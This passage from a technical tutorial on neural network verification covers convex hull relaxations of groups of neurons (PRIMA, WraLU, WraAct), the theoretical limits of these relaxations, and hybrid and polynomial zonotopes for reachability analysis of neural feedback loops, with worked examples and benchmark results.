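In the half where z₁ ≥ 0, the last inequality is a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₂ − z₁)/2 instead.

Finally, the method adds a₁, which equals 0 in the half where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ in the other half. Adding this value to the upper bound on a₂ in each half gives the same inequality, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. An inequality that holds on both halves also holds on their hull, so we get the fifth facet of the simplex again.

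A group of three neurons needs four hulls in four dimensions, two in five and one in six. Working in this order helps most with curved activations. For tanh and the sigmoid, PRIMA splits each neuron's range in two and encloses the curve between two lines on each part. Each new output then doubles the number of corners, so computing the hull directly in six dimensions is extremely slow.

### The partial double description method

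PRIMA computes each of these hulls with a faster relative of the double description method. Instead of adding inequalities one at a time, the partial version finds all its new ones in a single round, but it may miss some. Given two polytopes A and B, each with its inequalities and its corners, it takes these steps:

1. Test every inequality of A at every corner of B. Call it shared if it holds at all of them and failing if it doesn't.
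2. For every pair of a shared and a failing inequality, add a multiple of the failing one to the shared one, as large as possible while the sum still holds at every corner of B.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and put all the shared inequalities and sums in one list.
4. Remove an inequality if another one holds with equality at all the same corners.

Müller and colleagues describe these steps in the dual polytope, where every inequality is a point. In the dual, step 2 follows the segment between two points until the segment leaves the other polytope.

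In the half of the diamond where z₁ ≤ 0, let A be the triangle with a₂ = 0, which has corners (0, 0, 0), (-2, 0, 0) and (0, -2, 0). Let B be the triangle with a₂ = z₂, which has corners (0, 0, 0), (-2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The inequality 2 + z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0 holds on both triangles. The inequality −a₂ ≥ 0 holds on A but fails at (0, 2, 2). We add μ times this inequality to the first and get 2 + z₁ + z₂ − μa₂ ≥ 0. At (0, 2, 2) the left side is 4 − 2μ, so the largest possible μ is 2. Taking μ = 2 gives a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2, the upper face of the tetrahedron.

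The method is sound because every sum holds on both polytopes, and therefore on their hull. Each sum holds on A because both of its parts do, and on B because of how we chose μ. If the method misses other inequalities, the enclosure is larger than necessary but still contains the hull.

The running time is polynomial because the list grows only once. If each polytope has at most n inequalities and v corners, step 2 forms at most n²/4 sums in each direction. Comparing these sums in pairs takes most of the time, which gives a bound of order n⁴v + n² log n for one hull. There are still 2ᵏ sign patterns, so the groups have to stay small.

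The published pseudocode forms sums only from shared inequalities that hold strictly at every corner of the other polytope. It would miss the upper face we just found, because 2 + z₁ + z₂ is 0 at (-2, 0, 0). The paper's worked example includes a face that arises in the same way, so the software presumably allows equality.

The proof that the method is exact in up to three dimensions also has a gap, because it doesn't cover polytopes with no shared inequalities. For example, the square with corners (±2, ±2) and the diamond with corners (±3, 0) and (0, ±3) each stick out past every side of the other. Step 2 then has no inequalities to start from, so the method returns none, although the hull is an octagon. This extreme case can't occur in PRIMA, because A and B come from two halves of one polytope, and the inequalities of that polytope hold on both.

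PRIMA's approximation lost little precision on about 360 groups of three neurons in one digit classifier. Its enclosures had on average about 5% more volume than the exact hulls, while the triangles had four times the volume. PRIMA was about 200 times faster than the exact computation and produced 44 inequalities per group instead of 156. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024) later introduced another way to approximate these hulls, which the next section explains.

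### Results from 2021 and 2022

PRIMA first tries DeepPoly alone. If that fails, it solves a linear program with the joint inequalities, and if that fails too, it tightens the neurons' ranges and encodes some layers exactly with a mixed-integer program. Müller and colleagues ran PRIMA on the first 1,000 test images for each of several networks. The table shows how many images each tool proved robust. The last column gives the number of images for which no one had found a harmful change, which is the most any sound tool could prove robust.

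| Network | Largest change per pixel | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Not disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 441 | 429 | 510 | 842 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 506 | 528 | 612 | 911 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 0.12 | 347 | 436 | 640 | 733 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 0.3 | 736 | 771 | 775 | 790 |
| Objects, small convolutional | 2/255 | 399 | 398 | 458 | 481 |
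| Objects, residual | 8/255 | 245 | – | 248 | 248 |

PRIMA's average time per image ranged from 1.9 seconds on the residual network to 395 seconds on the network with 8 layers of 200 neurons. The gains were largest on the first three networks, which had ordinary training. The other three were trained to be more robust or easier to verify, which left less room for improvement. PRIMA settled every image on the residual network, which has 107,496 neurons, but Müller and colleagues note that an exact mixed-integer solver can also handle that network.

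The full tool does more than compute joint hulls, so they also tested its parts separately. These are the results for 100 images on the network with 5 layers of 100 neurons, where at most 90 could be robust:

| Method | Proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 21 | 2.6 |
| Triangles, with ranges tightened by linear programs | 27 | 24 |
| Groups of three | 28 | 17 |
| Groups of three, with ranges tightened by linear programs | 45 | 99 |
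| The same, with exact ranges in the second layer | 54 | 115 |
| The same, with the last two layers encoded exactly | 60 | 189 |

Joint hulls alone added 7 images to the 21, and tighter ranges alone added 6, but together they added 24. This is probably because tighter ranges give smaller input polytopes for the groups, and the joint inequalities make the linear programs that compute the ranges more precise. Groups of four took longer than groups of three and proved no more images.

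Exact hulls were no better in practice. With tightened ranges, PRIMA proved 52 of the 100 images using exact hulls, at 313 seconds per image, and 55 using approximate hulls, at 100 seconds per image. Exact hulls have more inequalities, so more of the linear programs ran out of time. On larger networks, solving the linear programs takes the most time. For the small convolutional network on objects, computing the joint inequalities took only 7% of the time.

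PRIMA was also the first tool to use joint hulls with tanh and the sigmoid. On a tanh network with 9 layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified 18 of 98 images in 0.4 seconds each, and PRIMA verified 52 in 186 seconds.

The gains were smaller on a network of 107,032 neurons that steers a car from camera images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, an attack produced an average steering error of 11.5°. The neuron-wise method guaranteed an average error of at most 18.4° and PRIMA at most 17.1°. PRIMA closed about a fifth of the gap between the neuron-wise bound and the attack's error, but took about 100 times as long.

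Branch and bound was already competitive with PRIMA. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that splits on the signs of neurons and runs on graphics processors, verified 43 of 100 images on one object classifier. PRIMA verified 57 and was almost four times faster. On a larger classifier, β-CROWN verified 46 images to PRIMA's 43 and was slightly faster. Müller and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, and current tools add joint inequalities to branch and bound as cutting planes.

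### Joint hulls have a barrier too

Taking the hull of a whole layer over the exact set of its inputs gives the exact maximum for a network with one hidden layer, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set and over its convex hull. With two hidden layers, the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

Suppose a network has one input x in [-1, 1], with a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x) in the first layer, a₃ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and a₄ = ReLU(a₁) in the second, and the output y = a₄ − a₃. Since a₁ − a₂ = x, both a₃ and a₄ equal a₁, so y is always 0. The points (x, a₁, a₂) form a bent line from (-1, 0, 1) through the origin to (1, 1, 0). Their hull also contains the midpoint of the two ends, (0, ½, ½), which no input produces. Evaluating the second layer exactly at this point gives a₃ = 0 and a₄ = ½, so y = ½. No enclosure of the second layer can exclude this value, because the midpoint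 is already in the layer's input set.

A hull that covers both layers at once would give the exact answer here. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that hulls covering any fixed number of layers still give inexact answers on some networks, and extends the result to tanh and the sigmoid.

Even so, the same paper proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which joint hulls, taken layer by layer, give exact bounds. No such guarantee is possible with neuron-wise enclosures. For the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, the groups of neurons can stay the same size as d grows. A verifier that splits the input set also needs fewer pieces to reach an exact answer with joint hulls than with neuron-wise enclosures.

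## Building the joint hull from its lower faces

PRIMA finds a joint hull by splitting the input polytope by sign pattern and merging the pieces. It does not use the fact that ReLU is convex, which means that ReLU's linear pieces already form the hull's lower faces and only the upper faces are missing. *ReLU Hull Approximation* introduces WraLU, a method that constructs the upper faces directly from the lower ones.

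### One edge and one corner

WraLU adds the outputs one at a time, as PRIMA does. Let X be the polytope of a group's inputs z. Adding the first output, a₁, takes five steps:

1. Write down the two lower faces. One is the part of X with z₁ ≤ 0, at height a₁ = 0. The other is the part with z₁ ≥ 0, at height a₁ = z₁. They meet in a crease at z₁ = 0.
2. Find the open edges, which are the edges of the lower faces that don't lie on the crease. Another face of the hull must meet the lower face at each of them.
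3. List the corners of X and compute a₁ at each one.
4. For each open edge, try the planes through that edge and one further corner, and keep a plane that has all the corners on one side.
5. Turn these planes into inequalities, and add a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ z₁.

The result has one more dimension than X, and the method uses it in place of X when adding a₂. In higher dimensions, the "edges" are themselves faces with many dimensions, but one extra point still fixes the hyperplane. Gift wrapping, an older convex hull algorithm, similarly tilts a plane around an edge until the plane touches the next corner.

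Step 4 takes only a few divisions. Suppose an open edge comes from the inequality g(z) ≥ 0 of X. If the edge lies on the flat lower face, the planes to try have the form g(z) = βa₁. WraLU computes g(z)/a₁ at every corner where a₁ isn't 0 and takes the smallest result as β, so g(z) ≥ βa₁ holds at all the corners. If the edge lies on the sloping face, a₁ − z₁ replaces a₁. The program doesn't have to check which face the edge is on, because it can try both forms and drop the one that gives β = 0. If both give 0, it keeps g(z) ≥ 0 unchanged.

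In the running example, X is the diamond with the inequalities 2 ± z₁ ± z₂ ≥ 0. For 2 + z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, the only corner where a₁ isn't 0 is (2, 0). There the left side is 4 and a₁ is 2, so β = 2 and the new inequality is

a₁ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

In the same way, 2 + z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 gives

a₁ ≤ 1 + (z₁ − z₂)/2.

The other two sides of the diamond give the same two inequalities. Together with a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ z₁, they describe a tetrahedron, which is the exact hull for one output. The triangle relaxation gives only a₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2, which is looser by |z₂|/2.

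To add a₂, we start from 2 + z₁ + z₂ − 2a₁ ≥ 0. Among the corners, a₂ is nonzero only at (0, 2), where it equals 2 and the left side equals 4. So β is 2 again, which gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. This is the fifth facet of the joint hull from the previous section, and the lower faces supply the other four. WraLU therefore finds the exact hull here and proves y₁ ≤ 2 without dividing the diamond into quarters.

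### Why the result is sound but not always exact

Each upper inequality requires an affine function of z, minus nonnegative multiples of the terms aᵢ and aᵢ − zᵢ, to be at least 0. These terms are convex functions of z, so the whole expression is concave and reaches its minimum over the polytope X at a corner. An inequality that holds at the corners of X therefore holds everywhere on X, so WraLU can ignore the hull's other corners, such as the origin in the running example. It computes the corners of X once, with the double description method, and then appends only the value of each new output.

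The restriction to nonnegative multiples also makes the method miss some faces. In the paper's example, X is the triangle with corners (-1, -1), (3, -1) and (-1, 3). The upper inequalities that WraLU finds are a₁ ≤ ¾(1 + z₁) and a₂ ≤ ¾(1 + z₂). These are just the upper lines of the triangle relaxation for the range [-1, 3], so the joint computation gains nothing. The exact hull has two more faces, one of which is

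3a₂ ≤ 2 − z₁ + 2z₂ + a₁.

At z = (0, 2) with a₁ = 0, this forces a₂ to equal 2, its true value, while WraLU allows anything up to 2.25. To write this face in WraLU's form, we would have to give a₁ the multiple -1.

For a group of d neurons whose input polytope has m inequalities and v corners, WraLU takes time of order d²mv once it has the corners. Finding the corners can still take exponential time, but this step works in the d input dimensions rather than the 2d dimensions of the full hull. The output size is predictable because each input inequality yields one upper inequality and each neuron adds two lower ones. The result can depend on the order in which the method adds the outputs, so a variant runs it in two opposite orders and keeps the inequalities from both.

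### Tests on polytopes and networks

The first experiments used random input polytopes with 12, 33 and 72 inequalities for groups of two, three and four neurons. The table gives volumes as multiples of the exact hull's volume:

| Method | Volume, 2 neurons | Volume, 3 neurons | Time, 4 neurons | Inequalities, 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 3.4 | 15 | 0.03 ms | 12 |
| PRIMA's method | 2.4 | 4.1 | 21 ms | 282 |
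| WraLU | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 ms | 80 |
| WraLU, both orders | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 ms | 152 |
| Exact hull | 1 | 1 | 596 s | 38,035 |

WraLU can also handle larger groups, with up to eight neurons in under 10 seconds. PRIMA's software stops at four.

The volume comparison makes WraLU look somewhat better than it is. PRIMA's method accepts only polytopes bounded by sums with coefficients -1, 0 and 1, so each random polytope first had to be enclosed in a larger one of that kind. Müller and colleagues had found an excess of only about 5% for groups of three when the input polytopes already had that form. The triangles are also at a disadvantage because, with only three inequalities per neuron, they include inputs outside the polytope. In the running example, that would raise their volume from 10/3 to 4.

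WraLU doesn't always produce fewer inequalities than PRIMA's method. For three neurons and an input polytope with 87 inequalities, WraLU returned 93 and PRIMA's method returned 52.

The more useful test runs both methods inside a verifier on the same input polytopes. *ReLU Hull Approximation* put WraLU into PRIMA and tested it on ten standard classifiers of digits and objects, with 100 images each. DeepPoly alone proved 490 of the 1,000 images robust. With groups of four neurons, PRIMA's own method and WraLU each raised the total to 581, and WraLU took 16% less time. WraLU with both orders proved 590, in 12% less time than PRIMA. On twelve mostly larger networks, with groups of three, WraLU proved 665 of 1,200 images and PRIMA proved 640, and WraLU was about 14% faster.

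These gains are much smaller than the speedup for a single hull, because other steps take most of the time. On one object classifier with nine hidden layers, WraLU cut the time spent on hulls from 949 to 467 seconds, but PRIMA's whole run took 15,404 seconds.

Larger groups helped up to a point. On the smallest digit network, PRIMA proved 65 images at best, in about an hour. Groups of five raised this to 71 in about two hours. Allowing more overlap produced 494,843 groups, and that run proved only 49 images in 32 hours.

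Very large sets of inequalities also cause rounding errors, which can make the linear program appear to have no solution. A poorly designed verifier would treat that result as a proof. In the experiments, such cases counted as failures. On the largest digit network, with groups of four, WraLU verified 46 images and PRIMA 53, and some of the failures came from rounding.

### Curved activations

WraLU works with little change for other convex, piecewise linear activations, such as the leaky ReLU and max pooling. A curved activation has no linear pieces, so we first have to enclose it between piecewise linear functions.

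The WraLU paper sketches this for ELU, an activation that equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z. Suppose we replace both ReLUs in the running example with ELUs. Over the range [-2, 2], the lowest value is e⁻² − 1, about -0.86. The larger of z and -0.86 is a lower bound with two linear pieces. For an upper bound, we can join the ends of the curved part with a straight line, which gives 0.43z for negative z and z for positive z. This upper bound is a leaky ReLU, so WraLU can find its upper faces. The result is

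a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.57 + 0.72(z₁ + z₂).

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this gives y₁ ≤ 2, which is again the exact maximum. Bounding each ELU separately by its best upper line gives only y₁ ≤ 2.57, which is too loose to prove y₁ ≤ 2.5.

In *WraAct*, Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) turn this idea into a general method. They add linear constraints that smooth out the bends of an activation and reduce the problem to functions with two linear pieces, which are easy to wrap. The method covers the sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They report that WraAct is on average 400 times faster and 150 times tighter than PRIMA's way of computing hulls, with half as many constraints. It handles groups of up to eight inputs in under 10 seconds. WraAct's advantage over PRIMA is larger than WraLU's, probably because of how PRIMA splits the range of every curved activation.

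In a test on 100 images, adding WraAct's constraints to a single-neuron verifier raised the number of proved images from under 10 to over 40. The low starting figure calls for some caution, because single-neuron results depend heavily on a tool's settings. In the WraLU experiments, CROWN proved 3 of 100 images on the smallest digit network and DeepPoly proved 44, although both use the same two lines per neuron. The comparison with PRIMA, in which WraAct proved up to 20 more images, is more informative. On residual networks with about 22,000 neurons, WraAct took less than a minute per image.

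*Support Triangle Machine* (Li and Hao, 2025) starts from single-neuron bounds instead of the activation function and "lifts" them into tighter bounds that involve several neurons. The method also takes one output at a time. It breaks the single-neuron enclosure into linear parts, lifts each part using a simple triangular structure, and combines the results into the input for the next output. In the running example, a perfect lift would turn a₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2 into the two inequalities that WraLU found. Because the method needs only single-neuron bounds, it could give an existing tool joint constraints without a new hull algorithm for each activation. Li and Hao proved the method correct and report better precision with little loss of speed.

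### What joint hulls can and can't express

Faster hulls leave open the theoretical question of which functions a verifier can bound exactly if we may choose the network that computes them. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) answered this for most of the common enclosures in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call an analysis precise for a network if it gives the exact output range on every input box.

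Every monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a network on which plain intervals are precise. With DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, this is also true of every convex piecewise linear function of one input. With joint hulls, it is true of every continuous piecewise linear function of one input, and the network needs only a single hidden layer.

With two inputs, neuron-wise enclosures are loose even for max(x₁, x₂). Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation cannot bound this function precisely, whichever ReLU network computes it. The obvious network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

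A joint hull can account for the dependence between x₁ − x₂ and x₂. Its constraints include ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives a maximum of 1. WraLU's division rule produces the same inequality, because 1 − x₂ and the ReLU both equal 1 at x = (1, 0), so β = 1. But the group has to include x₂, which passes through a stable neuron. Singh and colleagues' k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, and there is only one here, so it uses the triangle relaxation instead.

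Joint hulls have limits of their own in deeper networks, as the previous section showed with a small example. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that the error can be as large as we like. Take one input x in [-1, 1] and a first layer that outputs ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x). The outputs (u₁, u₂) follow a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). Let the rest of the network compute

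200|u₁ − 1| + 200|u₂ − ½|.

On the bent line, this is never less than 100. But the convex hull of the line contains the point (1, ½), where the value is 0. Any method that takes convex hulls layer by layer must therefore give a lower bound of 0 or less, so it can't even prove that the output is at least 1. Replacing 200 with a larger number increases the error. In other networks, the computed range can also be arbitrarily many times as long as the true one, so the problem isn't just one of scale.

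This example also shows that hulls over several layers have the same limit. Suppose a method computes exact hulls over any stretch of consecutive layers that makes up 90% of a network. We can separate the example's two halves with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding more until no such stretch includes parts of both halves. The method then gets the same wrong bound. The proof works for any fraction below 100%, so only a hull over the entire network is always exact, and computing that is as hard as the original problem.

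The theorem shows that every fixed method of this kind fails on some network, which may depend on the method. It doesn't give a single property that all such methods fail to prove, and it covers only methods that make a single pass without splitting. The paper's proofs are formalised in Lean.

### Two ways round the limit

One way is to change the network without changing its outputs. If the true range of an output y is [m, n], we can append a small network that computes

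m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every y between m and n unchanged and clips all other values to that interval. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. Both limits are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the joint hull of the two neurons, and the final bounds are exact no matter how loose the earlier bounds were.

For y₁ in the running example, m is 0 and n is 2. Suppose we start with the zonotope's range of [-1, 3]. A joint hull of the two new neurons tightens this to exactly [0, 2], while separate triangles give [-0.25, 2.25]. We can't use this construction to find the range, because we have to know m and n to build the extra layers. We use it to prove that a suitable network exists.

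The practical way to get exact bounds is to split the input set. If a part of the input set has a convex image after every layer, taking convex hulls adds no points, so layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds on that part. The running example needs no splitting, because the diamond, the triangle of hidden values and the output triangle are all convex. A method that splits until every neuron is stable needs four parts for the same example.

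The difference can be exponential. For the maximum of d numbers, computed by comparing two at a time, the images stay convex, so one part is enough. Splitting until all the neurons are stable takes 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts, which is 524,288 for 20 numbers. The difference isn't always this large, but the paper proves that full-layer hulls never need more parts in the worst case.

This comparison applies to computing exact ranges. A verifier that only has to prove y₁ ≤ 2.5 can stop as soon as its bound drops below 2.5, so it may need far fewer parts with either kind of enclosure. The theorem is also about the number of parts, not running time, and it assumes the hull of a whole layer, which is infeasible to compute for wide layers. With hulls of small groups, whether a verifier runs faster depends on how many parts it saves and how much longer it takes to solve the larger linear program on each one.

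## Non-convex sets and networks inside feedback loops

A network that steers a robot or an aircraft runs many times, unlike the networks in the earlier sections, which ran once per query. It reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and outputs a control, which changes the state it reads next. An engineer needs to know which states the loop can reach after 10 or 100 steps. Each step of the analysis starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so errors build up over time as well as over layers.

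### How a loop inflates the set

In the simplest loops, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u = f(x) is the network's output, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. The running example becomes such a loop if we let the next state be x − ½y. This changes each z to z − ReLU(z), which is the smaller of z and 0. After one step neither z is positive, so the network outputs 0 and the state stops changing. If the state starts in the square, the exact reachable set after every step is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1).

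Now suppose we compute the network's output set exactly, but combine it with the set of states as if the two were independent. This allows the state (-1, 1) to occur with the output (2, 2), which only the state (1, 1) produces, so the next state appears to be able to reach (-2, 0). Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, mention this shortcut as a trivial but conservative method. In the example, it makes the set 11 times too large after one step:

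| Method | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | [-1, 0] | [-1, 1] | 1 |
| State and output treated as independent | [-2, 1] | [-2, 2] | 11 |
| Zonotope with shared coefficients | [-1.5, 0.5] | [-1, 1] | 3.5 |
| Star with shared coefficients | [-1.5, 0] | [-1, 1] | 1.75 |

If we draw a box around the second set and repeat the step, the bound on x₂ grows to 3.5, then 5.75, and reaches 114 after ten steps, while the true bound is still 1. The zonotope and the star give much tighter bounds, even though they only enclose the network's outputs, because they express those outputs using the same coefficients as the state. With the star, both neurons are inactive after the first step, so its error stops growing.

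A computed set can also grow because the method encloses it in a poorly fitting shape at every step, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and we draw a new axis-aligned box around the rotated box each time. Every box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the exact set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it should be. Zonotopes avoid this growth under rotation because they represent every affine image exactly. But a ReLU network can make the set non-convex, and any convex enclosure then includes points outside the set.

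### Sets with switches

A hybrid zonotope can represent some non-convex sets exactly. It is a constrained zonotope in which some coefficients can only be -1 or 1. Each choice of values for these binary coefficients gives one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary coefficients is a union of up to 2ᵏ convex pieces.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, build the graph of one ReLU from two line segments. For z between -2 and 2, we can write it with a binary coefficient δ and two ordinary coefficients s and t:

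z = s + t − δ and a = ½ + t − ½δ, where |s| ≤ (1 + δ)/2 and |t| ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

If δ = 1, then t must be 0, which gives the points (s − 1, 0) on the flat part of the graph. If δ = −1, then s must be 0, which gives the points (t + 1, t + 1) on the rising part. The definition allows only equations, so four more coefficients serve as slack variables that turn the inequalities into equations.

A whole network takes four steps per layer:

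1. Apply the affine map to the centre and all the generators.
2. Find an interval that contains each neuron's input. Stable neurons need no binary coefficient. For each unstable neuron, make a copy of the ReLU graph with its own coefficients.
3. Add one equation per copy, which makes the z in the graph equal to the z in the set.
4. Pass the values of a on to the next layer.

If we keep each state x with its network output, we get the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). Each state stays paired with its control u = f(x), so applying Ax + Bu to this set gives the exact next set of states.

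Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, found a smaller representation of the ReLU graph by intersecting parallelograms. For each neuron, it needs four ordinary coefficients, one binary coefficient and two equations, plus the equation that connects it to the previous layer. An ACAS Xu network over its input box needs 1,205 ordinary coefficients, 300 binary ones and 900 equations, according to *zonoLAB* (2023), which describes a MATLAB toolbox for these sets. The exact set therefore needs only modest memory, however many pieces it has. Zhang and Xu's original method cut the set in two at each neuron and then formed the union, so the representation could double in size at each neuron.

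The difficulty returns when we want to find the set's maximum in some direction or check whether it meets an unsafe set. Either task requires solving a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per binary coefficient. The program resembles Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding from the first section, and the solver may again have to search exponentially many sign patterns. The advantage is that we can map the set, intersect it and carry it to the next time step before solving any optimization problem. Ortiz and colleagues also note that we can reuse the network's representation when the input set changes.

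The number of binary coefficients grows linearly with time. A controller with 20 neurons adds at most 20 per step, or 200 after ten steps. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that supports hybrid zonotopes, but reports that they only scale to small networks so far.

Exact methods can be fast on small feedback loops. Zhang and Xu tested a double integrator, a simple model of a mass pushed along a line, over two time steps. Their exact method took 0.15 seconds, about half as long as a method that stored the pieces separately. A method based on linear programs took 0.03 seconds, but its final set was 334% too large. Splitting the initial set reduced this excess to 23% but raised the time to 2.3 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programs took 109 seconds, and its final set was 79% too large.

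### Relaxing some of the switches

If we let δ take any value between -1 and 1, the ReLU graph becomes the triangle from the neuron-wise enclosures. Doing this for every neuron removes all the switches, so we can answer a query by solving a linear program, but the upper bound on y₁ in the running example goes back to 3.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) relaxes only some of the neurons. The method first uses CROWN to compute an interval for every neuron at every time step. It then ranks the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, keeps binary coefficients for a chosen number of the top-ranked ones, and relaxes the rest. Raising this number can only shrink the computed set, which is exact once every unstable neuron keeps its binary coefficients.

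In the running loop, both triangles have area 2. The set after one step has area 1.75 with a limit of 0 binary coefficients, 1.5 with a limit of 1, and 1 with a limit of 2. With a limit of 1, the lower bound on x₁ is still -1.5, so keeping one neuron exact shrinks the set but doesn't help with every property. The ranking is a heuristic, because a neuron with a large triangle may have almost no effect on the property being checked.

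A different approach is to build the set so that relaxing all the switches gives its exact convex hull. Such a set is called sharp. Zhang and Xu claimed in their original paper that their sets are always sharp, but this is false for some deep networks. One counterexample is the two-layer network from the section on joint hulls. Its output is always 0, but relaxing its switches lets the output reach ½.

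*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) shows how large a sharp set can become. Its example is the region where the output of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons exceeds a threshold. The relaxation of the sharp set has 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints. By the zonoLAB count, an ordinary hybrid zonotope for the whole network has only 102 generators and 60 constraints, but its relaxation is generally looser than the convex hull.

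### Working backward from an unsafe set

The backward reachable set of a loop contains the states from which the system enters a given target set. If the target is unsafe, the system should avoid these states. The 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues starts from the pairs (x, u) of states and controls, adds the condition that Ax + Bu lies in the target, and keeps only x. The condition adds one equation per state variable, and the result is again a hybrid zonotope.

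Suppose x₁ ≤ -0.75 is unsafe in the running loop. The states that lead there in one step form the mirror image of the region we found earlier for the false property y₁ ≤ 1.5. We needed three stars to describe that region, but a single hybrid zonotope describes all of it.

The 2026 paper extends this to recurrent networks, which have a memory. In such a network, a hidden layer computes

hₜ = ReLU(W₁hₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ + v),

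where hₜ₋₁ is the layer's own output from the previous step. Both hₜ₋₁ and xₜ depend on the initial state, so treating them as independent would inflate the set in the same way as before. One could avoid this by unrolling the network into a long feed-forward one, with a copy of every layer for each time step. Zhang and Xu instead store pairs of values with shared coefficients, including all pairs of an initial state and the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the first member of these pairs to an initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the second to a target gives the backward one. The set still gains a binary coefficient for each unstable neuron at each step, so avoiding unrolling doesn't avoid the growth.

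The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with 4 hidden neurons models the carts, and a second one, with 8 hidden neurons, controls them. After five steps there were only 9 unstable neurons, so the exact reachable set was easy to compute. The first network learned the carts' motion from data, so a proof about this loop applies to real carts only as far as that network is accurate.

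Checking safety over T time steps takes T mixed-integer programs, whether one works forward or backward. Zhang and Xu generally prefer to work forward, because the initial set is usually much smaller than the whole state space, so fewer neurons are unstable. The backward set is most useful when the forward test fails, since any initial state inside it starts a concrete unsafe run.

### Polynomials instead of lines

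Most physical systems aren't linear. The forces on an aircraft involve products, sines and cosines, so a reachable set can be curved as well as bent. A polynomial zonotope can follow such curves, because its generators can have products and powers of the coefficients in front of them:

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₁²g₃ + α₁α₂g₄ + …

A polynomial zonotope is a set of points given by polynomials in coefficients that range over [-1, 1]. For example, the points (α, α²) with α in [-1, 1] form an arc of a parabola. The set usually also has some ordinary generators with coefficients of their own. Adding or multiplying polynomials gives another polynomial, so these sets can pass through any polynomial system without error.

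Polynomial zonotopes also preserve nonlinear dependencies that ordinary zonotopes lose. Suppose x ranges over [-1, 1], one step computes q = x², and a later step computes q − ½x². A polynomial zonotope can represent x as α, so the result is ½α², which lies in [0, 0.5]. An ordinary zonotope has to replace each square with a separate term that ranges over [0, 1], so it gives [-0.5, 1].

A polynomial also fits a ReLU better than a line. Over [-2, 2], ReLU(z) differs from z/2 + z²/4 + 1/8 by at most 1/8, while the zonotope's line has an error of up to ½. Using this parabola for both neurons of the running example gives

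y₁ = x₁ + ½(x₁² + x₂²) + ¼, with an error of at most ¼.

The largest possible value is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, which is just enough to prove y₁ ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

The number of possible terms in a polynomial grows quickly with its degree and number of variables, so tools have to simplify the polynomials regularly. Finding the exact maximum of a polynomial is also hard in general, but bounding each term separately was enough here.

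### Following a system through continuous time

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Tools use Taylor models to enclose the reachable states of systems that obey differential equations, where the state changes continuously between control updates. The result, called a flowpipe, is a sequence of enclosures that each cover a short period of time.

To prove that an error interval is large enough, a tool can guess one and test it. Take the equation dx/dt = −x with a starting value x₀ in [-1, 1]. Over a time step of 0.1, the solution is roughly x₀(1 − t). We guess an error of at most 0.01, substitute the polynomial with this error into the right side of the equation, and integrate. The result differs from x₀(1 − t) by at most

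0.1²/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006.

The new error, 0.006, is less than the guess of 0.01, so the guess was valid and 0.006 can replace it. If the new error had been larger than the guess, the tool would have tried a larger guess or a shorter step.

When a neural network is in the feedback loop, some tools use Taylor models for the physics and CROWN for the controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports that earlier combinations typically turned the Taylor model into a box before passing it to the network, which again lost the link between state and control. The paper's tool, DiffReach, published in May 2026, makes CROWN use the same slope for the upper and lower lines. The two parallel lines then form a linear Taylor model, so the coefficients stay shared through the whole loop.

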